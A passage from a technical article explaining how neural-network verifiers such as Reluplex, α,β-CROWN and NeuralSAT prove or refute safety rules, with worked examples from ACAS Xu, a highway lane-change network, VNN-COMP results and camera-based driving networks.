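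A solver can also guess the whole activation pattern first. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) uses two programs to do this. The first proposes an on or off state for every ReLU while ignoring the weights, and the second checks the proposal against the weights. If the proposal fails, the second program returns a short explanation that also excludes similar proposals. For the small network, the explanation might be that $y$ can't exceed 2 with the left-hand ReLU off, which excludes two of the four patterns.

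### Why no method is fast on every network

The question that these solvers answer is NP-complete. In practical terms, checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a method that quickly found one whenever it existed would also solve a great many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning logical formulas into networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an example with four variables, here called $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, in which $\vee$ means "or":

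$$(p \vee q \vee r) \wedge (\neg p \vee q \vee \neg r) \wedge (\neg q \vee r \vee s).$$

The task is to make every bracket true by choosing true or false for each variable. Four variables have only 16 combinations, but each additional variable doubles that number.

To build the network, let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "Not $x$" becomes $1 - x$, and each bracket becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3),$$

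where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the values of its three terms. This equals 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the brackets, so its output is 3 only if all three brackets are true. With $q$ and $s$ true and the others false, the output is 3. With $p$ and $r$ true and the others false, the second bracket fails and the output is 2. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches 3 has therefore solved the formula.

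The construction still has to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. If every input is 1/2, the three terms in each bracket add up to 1.5, every bracket outputs 1, and any formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added a small network to each input to prevent this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it permits every value from 0 to 1. Their replacement computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

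which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Requiring it to be zero repairs the proof, so the original claim was correct even though the argument for it was not.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains as hard when the network has only one hidden layer and one output, or when its weights and constants take only three values. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If their number stays below a fixed limit, a solver can try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, and the time grows only moderately with the rest of the network.

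NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a trained network, which was not built to encode a logical puzzle, may not be one of them. Developers have reason not to expect a tool that is fast on every network, but they can't use NP-completeness to predict how long a particular network will take to check.

### Ten rules for an aircraft

The best-known test of Reluplex used networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system was designed around a table that scores each possible manoeuvre in each situation. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes as too large for current avionics. Researchers trained networks to imitate the table, and the resulting prototype needs less than 3 MB.

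It consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The lowest score is the best. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

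Engineers had tested ACAS X in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient and checked ten properties with Reluplex. The first is the rule from Albarghouthi's book about a fast aircraft and a distant, slow intruder.

| Situation | Required output | Verdicts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 unknown | 109.6 |
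| 2. Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50.1 |
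| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 unknown | timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Far-away intruder | "Clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36 and left five undecided. The hours exclude the five undecided cases.

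All but one of the violations concern property 2, and they turned out to be acceptable behaviour that the rule wrongly prohibited. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

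Verification times differ widely, even though the networks are all the same size. Property 4 took about five minutes per network, and property 1 took nearly three hours per proved network. Property 4 confines the intruder to a narrow region straight ahead, while property 1 allows it in any direction and on any heading. Property 7, which timed out, covers almost every input the network accepts. But property 5 took over five hours despite its fairly narrow input set, so the size of the set is only a rough guide to how long verification takes.

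Reluplex split ReLUs about 37,000 times for each network on which it proved property 1, while 300 ReLUs allow up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had a solution, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three, and each of the four SMT solvers solved at most two. Gurobi's result probably understates how well mixed-integer programming can perform, because Katz and colleagues gave it a very large $M$ instead of one fitted to each neuron.

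These times are from 2017. The 2025 competition still used ACAS Xu as a benchmark and limited the combined running time for any benchmark to six hours. The 45 networks are the most widely used reference implementation in the literature, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

In ACAS Xu, the table specifies what the network should do. Few driving networks have such a specification, and a network that learned to drive from recorded traffic has no such table. Researchers have used the table to check ACAS Xu networks against more than a list of rules. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a hybrid design in which researchers divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network can give is consistent with the table.

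### The highway experiment

Cheng and colleagues tried their certification proposal on a network of this kind, a motion predictor for highway driving. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own recent speeds, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. It outputs a probability distribution over actions, each of which combines a sideways speed with a forward acceleration. The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. One curve might represent staying in the lane and another moving left.

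The rule was that the network must not suggest a large leftward speed when a vehicle is on the left. The group turned this into a condition a solver can check by limiting the mean of the distribution. They first made sure that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous behaviour. Then they used the mixed-integer encoding to find the largest mean leftward speed each network could produce with a vehicle on the left. They ran the solver on a rented machine with 12 processor cores.

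| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Largest mean leftward speed (m/s) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.688 | 5.4 |
| 4 × 20 | 0.467 | 549.1 |
| 4 × 25 | 2.109 | 28.2 |
| 4 × 40 | 1.959 | 645.9 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.728 | 13,351.2 |
| 4 × 60 | not found | timed out |
| 4 × 60 | proved never above 3 | 11,059.8 |

The researchers were surprised that networks trained on the same data did not all satisfy the rule. The paper doesn't state the limit that separated them, and the results depend heavily on that limit. At 3 m/s, all six networks pass. At 2 m/s, the 4 × 25 network fails, and at 1 m/s, the 4 × 40 and 4 × 50 networks fail as well. At 2.5 m/s, the limit used for the small network, the largest network remains undecided and the other five pass.

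The largest speed in the table is more than four times the smallest, although none of the networks was trained on a risky example. This is good evidence that clean data cannot replace an analysis of the trained network. The paper gives no figures for how well each network predicts motion, so we can't conclude that the 4 × 20 network is the best driver of the six.

A limit on the mean also doesn't limit each individual action. Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.6 to staying in the lane at 0 m/s and 0.4 to moving left at 4 m/s. The mean is 1.6 m/s, well below the limit of 3 m/s, but a car that draws its action at random will move left at about 4 m/s 40% of the time. Even with a single bell curve, a mean of 1.7 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s put about 10% of the actions above 3 m/s. The proof covers the car's behaviour only if the car acts on the mean. Otherwise the engineer needs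 further conditions on the centre and width of each curve, and even these can only make a high speed unlikely, because a bell curve never reaches zero. A separate check that rejects any action above the limit would be simpler.

The times don't rise steadily with network size. The 4 × 25 network has more neurons than the 4 × 20 one, but the solver finished it almost 20 times faster. This may be because the interval bounds fixed more of its ReLUs in advance, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how many were left unfixed. They also list only one network of each size, so the table is a poor basis for predicting how long another network would take.

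For the largest network, the solver could prove a limit of 3 m/s in about three hours but could not find the exact maximum. Proving a limit is often easier because the solver can drop any case as soon as its bound falls to 3. To find the maximum, it has to keep splitting cases until no remaining case could beat the best value found so far. In the small network, the first fractional bound proves that $y$ never exceeds 3, while finding the maximum of 2 requires splits. A developer who only needs to show that a network obeys a rule should therefore check the rule's limit instead of computing the maximum.

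The 4 × 60 network has only 240 hidden neurons, and Cheng and colleagues listed better scalability as one need for further research. They suggested that quantized networks, which store numbers with very few digits, might be easier to verify because an SMT solver could reason about strings of bits instead of real numbers.

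## Combining the two methods, and how far the tools scale

Static analysis is fast but cannot determine whether the small lane-change network satisfies the rule $y \le 2.5$. Mixed-integer programming can, but it solves a linear program for every case. The strongest current tools split the problem into cases, as symbolic reasoning does, and compute bounds quickly, as static analysis does.

### Branch and bound with fast bounds

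The verifier starts by bounding the output over the whole square of inputs. The linear bounds give a maximum of 3, which is above the limit of 2.5 m/s, so the verifier has no proof yet and looks for a counterexample. It usually starts at some input and follows the gradient, repeatedly moving the input in the direction that raises $y$. If the limit were 1.5 m/s, this search would succeed almost at once. At (0.2, 0.6) the output is 0.8, and raising either input raises it further. Adding 0.4 to both gives an output of 1.6 at (0.6, 1). With the real limit of 2.5 m/s, the search fails because $y$ never exceeds 2.

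The verifier now has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it splits the question. Suppose it picks the left-hand ReLU. Where $a + b < 0$, this ReLU is off and only the right-hand one contributes, so $y \le 2$ and this half is settled. In the other half the left-hand ReLU is on and outputs exactly $a + b$, while the right-hand one still needs its upper line:

$$y \;\le\; (a + b) + \left(\frac{a - b}{2} + 1\right) = \frac{3a + b}{2} + 1 \;\le\; 3.$$

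This half is still open, so the verifier splits it on the right-hand ReLU. If that ReLU is on, $y = 2a$, and if it is off, $y = a + b$. Neither can exceed 2, which proves the rule after two splits. The bounds match the mixed-integer solver's, but no step required a linear program.

The verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting the square at $a = 0$ gives a bound of about 1.33 for the lower part and 2.67 for the upper part. A second cut at $a = 0.5$ replaces the 2.67 with 1.8 and 2.4, so three pieces are enough for the proof. If the verifier cuts $b$ instead, the first cut leaves both parts at 2.67 and the proof needs four pieces. Tools therefore put a lot of effort into choosing what to split.

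Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about $2 \times 10^{25}$ boxes for the 84 inputs of the highway network. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones. In the worst case, splitting ReLUs still produces $2^N$ parts.

### What α,β-CROWN adds

A split adds information about the inputs, and simple bound propagation throws some of it away. Suppose the speed limit fell as the other vehicle went faster, so that the verifier had to bound $y + b$ instead of $y$. In the half where the left-hand ReLU is off, the upper line gives

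$$y + b \;\le\; \frac{a - b}{2} + 1 + b = \frac{a + b}{2} + 1.$$

Over the whole square this reaches 2, at (1, 1). But that input has $a + b = 2$ and so lies outside the half in question, where $a + b$ is never positive. β-CROWN makes use of this by subtracting $\beta(a + b)$ from the right-hand side, for some $\beta \ge 0$. In this half the subtraction can only raise the bound, so the bound stays valid:

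$$y + b \;\le\; \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\right)(a + b) + 1.$$

With $\beta = 1/2$ the bound is 1, the exact maximum. The tool uses gradient steps to adjust the values of β and the slopes α from static analysis together. Without the split constraints, even fixing every ReLU would not guarantee an exact answer.

α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, like the earlier $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) \le 1 + b$. The tool can derive some of them from its own search. If it has shown that no counterexample has the left-hand ReLU off and the right-hand one on, it can add $d_2 \le d_1$ for the two switches and so tighten the bounds on parts it has not yet settled.

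For the 2025 competition, its developers added a step that discards parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample. In the small network, the first bound was $y \le a + 2$, so an output above 2.5 requires $a > 0.5$. The verifier can discard the rest of the square and bound what remains, which gives 2.4 and proves the rule without a split. The developers say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that this step cut total running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

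Finally, α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors, which can bound many parts at once. Linear programs are much harder to run this way, which is much of the reason for replacing them with looser but simpler bounds.

### What NeuralSAT adds

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a branch contains no counterexample, it identifies which of the branch's choices were responsible and stores them as a rule.

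Suppose that in a large network NeuralSAT has fixed ReLU 4 on, ReLU 9 off and ReLU 17 on, and the bounds then exclude a counterexample. If the states of ReLUs 9 and 17 alone are enough to exclude it, NeuralSAT records the clause "9 is on or 17 is off", which also holds in every branch where ReLU 4 is off. Whenever the search later turns ReLU 17 on, it can also turn ReLU 9 on without computing another bound. The inequality $d_2 \le d_1$ above is the arithmetic counterpart of such a clause.

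NeuralSAT's developers emphasise that it needs no tuning for each kind of problem. This matters more to a car maker than to a competition team, which can spend weeks adjusting a tool's settings.

### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. Its organisers run all entries on rented computers of equal cost. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, and running out of time or answering "unknown" earns none. A wrong answer loses 150 points. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

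The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for form the regular track, which determines the main ranking. Seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. For July 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. These are the scores of the seven best-known entries:

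| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |

Vibecheck did surprisingly well, coming within 3% of a tool with years of research behind it. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines published methods such as zonotopes, adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, though most instances have no independently known answer to check against.

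The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry, show roughly how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample by gradient, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds once, and stops if neither settles the question. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. Across the regular track it settled 1,551 of 3,373 instances, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. This gap overstates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and settled nothing on several benchmarks. Still, branch and bound seems necessary for most proofs but not for most violations, which a good search can find.

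### What the scores mean on particular networks

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks from 2025.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45, with 13,000 parameters each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 3, with 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | 1, with a much smaller core than the original | 72 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
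| Small vision transformers | 2, with 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 | 1, with 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Tools now check ACAS Xu much faster than Reluplex, which needed hours for some of these proofs. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 instances, and nnenum needed less than two seconds for some of them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck also settled them all. Engineers no longer need a research group to run such checks, because MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains how to run them in a 2026 release of MATLAB.

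α,β-CROWN settled 43 of the 45 traffic sign instances (96%), and every one was a violation. No other tool settled any. The networks' weights and the values passed between neurons are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, which saves memory and energy in a car. The two better networks classify over 95% of German test signs correctly. The property required a network to keep its answer when every pixel changed by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Nine instances allowed a change of only 1, and at most two of these were undecided, so in at least seven cases a sign changed class under an alteration that no driver would notice.

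The fortiss group had hoped that networks with very coarse numbers would be easier to verify. This benchmark can't show whether they are, because so few of its properties might hold that there was almost nothing to prove.

YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. The competition's version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. An instance counts as proved if at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence after any small change to the image. This is a weak requirement for driving, because the network could meet it and still report a pedestrian who isn't there or put the box in the wrong place.

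NNV reported 71 proofs on the YOLO benchmark, ten more than α,β-CROWN, but this is poor evidence that it is the more powerful tool. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the published results don't separate these from proofs. On another image benchmark that year, 19 of NNV's 190 claimed proofs conflicted with counterexamples once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences.

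Transformers are harder for all the tools because they contain multiplications between computed values and other operations that a ReLU network lacks. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, classify about 60% of small photographs correctly, and are checked against changes of 1/255 per pixel. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 instances, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. These shares would be higher on ordinary images, because the designers had already removed images where they could find a violation or where a simple CROWN-like bound was enough for a proof. The α,β-CROWN team designed both this benchmark and the YOLO one, and naturally chooses problems that its tool can attempt.

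### Why the parameter count misleads

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 1,900 times as many parameters as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every instance on it. The instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A single pixel affects only a small patch of the first layer. If the change is small, most ReLUs in later layers stay on or off, as they were for the original image, and the verifier can treat them as linear. It then has to analyze only a tiny part of what the network can do. Kaulen and colleagues don't state how large the whole-image changes were, so the 17 proofs are no evidence that VGG-16 resists changes large enough to matter on the road.

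Small networks can also be hard to verify. A benchmark called cersyve contains control networks with at most about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, but the property must hold for every state that the controlled system can be in. In 2025 PyRAT proved 13 of the 17 true properties on VGG-16 but only two of the six on these tiny networks. A year later it proved five of the six. Tools get more time for VGG-16, about 20 minutes per instance against a minute and a half under the 2026 limits, but that hardly accounts for a 30,000-fold difference in size.

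The number of undecided ReLUs is a better guide. A tool called ReluSplitter demonstrates this by making a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a sum $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that its ReLU is always on. An engineer can replace $z$ with

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z),$$

which equals $z$ for every value. But $z - 2$ ranges from −1 to 1, so the verifier now has two undecided ReLUs where it had none. On a 2025 benchmark made by adding undecided ReLUs to older problems in this general way, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 instances, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. The set includes unaltered originals and some image networks, so these figures can't isolate the effect, but nnenum's 11% is far from its perfect score on ACAS Xu.

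Wider input sets and deeper networks leave more ReLUs undecided, but training can offset both. Two photograph benchmarks use networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which their designers trained using CROWN bounds. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of the instances on one benchmark and 87.5% on the other, even though the designers had removed the easiest images. In 2026, it settled 80% on the first, but with a newly drawn set of images.

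Konstantin Kaulen more directly measured the effect of training, using six networks trained with MTL-IBP, one of the methods that penalise loose bounds. For each network, he gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
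| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Fewer images are left undecided for the networks trained for the larger change, even though each check covers a larger set of inputs. But these networks lose more than a quarter of their accuracy. At 2/255, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy by almost two points and lowered certified accuracy by almost six. The wide network may be less resistant to change, or it may be just as resistant but harder to check, since the share of undecided images rose by nearly eight points, more than certified accuracy fell. A developer choosing between the two networks could not tell from these figures which explanation is right.

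### Networks that drive cars

In 2017 the fortiss group's solver failed on a highway network with 240 hidden neurons. An ACAS Xu network has more, so a current tool could probably find the highway network's exact maximum. With 84 inputs, the network has too many for a tool to split the input ranges, but the tool could split ReLUs instead. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances of a text-classification benchmark with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs, each within 20 seconds. Those networks have only one hidden layer, however, and nobody has reported running a 2026 tool on the original highway network.

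Networks that drive from camera images are much larger. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an open research model released in January 2026, plans a path from camera video and has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 100,000 times as many as the competition's transformers.

As VGG-16 shows, size alone would not stop a verifier from answering a narrow question about such a model, such as whether its path changes when one pixel does. A traffic rule is much broader. "Whenever a vehicle is on the left" covers countless images that differ in nearly every pixel, so almost no neuron would keep a fixed state. The competition's transformers were checked against far smaller changes, of 1/255 per pixel, and its designers first had to simplify them by cutting the number of layers and replacing a standard operation. Even then, the best tool left more than a third of the filtered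 instances undecided. Nothing in either year's results suggests that a tool could prove that a model like Alpamayo obeys a traffic rule.

The tools can verify small networks that take measured distances and speeds as input. One new benchmark in Ladner and colleagues has 50 queries about a single network for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The benchmark uses VNN-LIB 2.0, which every benchmark in the 2026 competition now supports. A developer who wants proofs can therefore use a small network of this kind, instead of the large model, for the safety-relevant decision. In many cars, however, the distances and speeds it receives come from another network that processes camera images.

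## From camera images to the terms of a rule

The highway network in the fortiss case study had inputs for the nearest vehicle in each direction, so an engineer could express "a vehicle is on the left" as a limit on a few numbers. A camera network receives only the brightness of each pixel, and the vehicle on the left could be a white van in sunlight, a motorcycle in the rain or the front half of a lorry at the edge of the picture. No list of pixel limits includes all of these images and excludes those of an empty lane. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could describe every possible stop sign in pixels could program the detector by hand, without a neural network.

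Two sets of images are easy to define, but neither is much use for a traffic rule. The first is the familiar set of images made by small pixel changes to a single photograph, which would cover only near-copies of one picture of one van. An engineer could allow larger changes, but Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set large enough to include the same scene at night also includes images that no camera could form. The second set contains every possible image, including images of every vehicle, but almost all of it is noise, and a verifier will probably find a violation there.

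Researchers have therefore sought substitutes for the missing description. Most of these substitutes are themselves trained networks, so they can be wrong, and their mistakes carry over to any proof that relies on them.

### Reading the condition from inside the network

Chih-Hong Cheng, the first author of the 2017 proposal, returned to the problem in 2020 with Huang and other colleagues in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network developed by Audi that turns a camera image into the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The network runs as a standby for a conventional system that first finds objects and lane markings. They wanted to prove that the network follows rules such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

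People first label a set of images according to whether the road bends to the right. A small second network, the characterizer, is then trained to reproduce the labels. It takes as input the values of the neurons in one of the last layers of the Audi network, rather than the image itself. A solver then searches for values of those neurons at which the characterizer outputs a right-hand bend while the remaining layers steer far left. If there are none, no image that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend can break the rule, because every image produces some set of values at that layer. The solver can ignore all the earlier layers, which makes the method feasible for networks with millions of neurons.

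The solver still needs a range for each of the late neurons. Static analysis can compute one by starting from all possible images, but these ranges are too wide, and the counterexamples correspond to images without texture, which experts reject. Cheng and his colleagues therefore record the values that the training images produce. If a neuron's value always stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 for those images, the proof assumes that it will stay in that range on the road, and a program in the car gives a warning whenever it leaves the range.

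The small lane-change network shows how much this can help. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are now two late neurons of a camera network instead of measured quantities, and that the limit is 1.5 m/s. Over the whole square from −1 to 1, the network reaches 2 m/s and breaks the limit. If both neurons stayed between −0.7 and 0.7 for all the training images, the maximum within that range is 1.4 m/s, and the rule holds as long as the car gives no warning. For the Audi network, ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

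With images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in a bend, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. The more telling failure was that a characterizer for traffic in the adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance. They explain that a network discards information that is irrelevant to its output, so the last layers may contain no trace of the neighbouring vehicle.

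"A vehicle is on the left" is the condition in the highway rule, so the method failed on the rule that fortiss had started with. If the failure means that the last layers contain nothing about the vehicle, the network can't take it into account, and any image that makes it move left would probably still do so if a vehicle were there. Cheng and his colleagues expect that one could construct such a counterexample by collecting more data or attacking the network.

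If the characterizer reports a bend on a straight road, the solver checks more cases than necessary, but if it misses a real bend, the proof doesn't cover that image. Cheng and his colleagues write $\gamma$ for the probability that an image shows the condition and the characterizer misses it. They claim only a statistical guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided that the network behaves safely on any training images that the characterizer missed.

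That figure can make the proof look stronger than it is. Suppose one image in ten shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses one bend in 50. Then $\gamma$ is 0.2% and the guarantee is 99.8%, although 2% of the bends are uncovered. If the condition occurs in only one image in 10,000, even a characterizer that never recognises it on the road gives a guarantee of 99.99%. The share of missed bends among all bends is the better figure to report. Either figure must be estimated from labelled images, which requires the same statistics as testing. By the $3/r$ rule, showing that $\gamma$ is below one in a million takes about three million independent images without a miss.

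### Putting a second network into the rule

A characterizer depends on what the driving network has kept. Xie, Kersting and Neider avoid this by training a separate network on the images themselves and writing it into the property. If $f$ is the driving network and $g$ is a network that detects stop signs, the rule becomes

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate} \qquad \text{for every image } x.$$

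They call $g$ a specification network. The solver encodes both networks in full and searches for an image for which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs anything other than "slow down". In 2022 they had to extend Marabou to accept such a query. VNN-LIB 2.0 now allows a query to declare several networks.

This assumes that $g$ recognizes stop signs correctly. If both networks learned from the same pictures, both may miss a sign with a sticker on it, and the proof will still succeed. Xie and colleagues therefore want $g$ to have different training data, and preferably a different architecture and training settings too. They suggest that regulators or technical inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks, so that every manufacturer would have to meet the same definition of a stop sign.

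Their experiments were much smaller than this. They used German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and only ten of the 43 kinds. The classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the detectors had three layers of five. For each kind of sign, the property required the classifier to agree whenever the detector recognised that sign, and the solver proved it for every pair of networks. A similar test on handwritten digits produced only counterexamples and one timeout.

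Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains why the traffic-sign networks passed. These proofs warrant caution because the property sets no limits on the image, so it covers even pure noise. Two tiny networks trained separately would be unlikely to agree on every possible image. They could do so if the detector very rarely outputs "yes", and if it never does, the rule holds for any driving network. Before relying on such a proof, a developer should check how many real signs the detector recognises.

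The digit example has the opposite problem. The solver searches for any disagreement between the two networks, so it finds the detector's mistakes as readily as the classifier's. If the detector mistakes a patch of noise for a stop sign, the driving network appears to violate the rule by driving on. Someone then has to inspect the counterexample to decide which network was wrong.

To reduce the number of meaningless counterexamples, Xie and colleagues use another kind of specification network, an autoencoder. It compresses an image and rebuilds it, but it has learned to do this only for images like its training data, so a large error in the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unfamiliar. They checked the property that the digit classifier is confident in its answer whenever the autoencoder rebuilds the image well. The property still failed, but the counterexamples they show resemble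 digits. Without the autoencoder, they found no counterexamples that looked close to the original data. An engineer can learn more from a misread digit than from noise, even if the autoencoder is an imperfect test of whether an image is familiar.

*Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a short assessment by appliedAI, points out that defining, training and verifying the reference networks is itself difficult. The limits on network size also affect this method more than Cheng's, because the solver has to analyze two networks starting from the pixels, instead of only the last layers of one.

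### Generating the images from the condition

A network can also generate images from a condition instead of recognising the condition in an image. A conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator takes a description, such as "the car ahead is 20 m away", and a few random numbers that represent everything else in the scene, and outputs an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, an engineer can connect the generator's output to the input of the driving network. The combined network takes a distance and a few other numbers, so its input set is again a box.

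Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. (Sydney Katz led this work; Guy Katz led Reluplex.) They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 m of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two random numbers. They trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate a typical image generator, which verifiers of the time could not handle.

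They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering commands in each, and used these ranges to work out where the aircraft could go next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. If the error is below 10 degrees, it also gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. These results are stated in terms of position and heading, as a safety engineer would want.

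The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To find out how much it leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This showed that one version of the generator failed to reproduce large parts of the dashed centre line. The version they used came much closer to the training images, and its worst error was a slight shift in the angle of an edge line. But the comparison uses images from the same 200 m in the same simulator, so it can't show what happens in the rain or on another runway. The researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work.

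They also changed the input set after seeing the first results. The generator often drew unrealistic images when its random numbers were near the ends of their range, so they cut the range from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. With two random numbers, this removes 36% of the possible combinations. The distance to the training images hardly increased, so the cut was probably harmless. In other cases, the same step could remove real but awkward images, so a developer who took it would have to show that it didn't.

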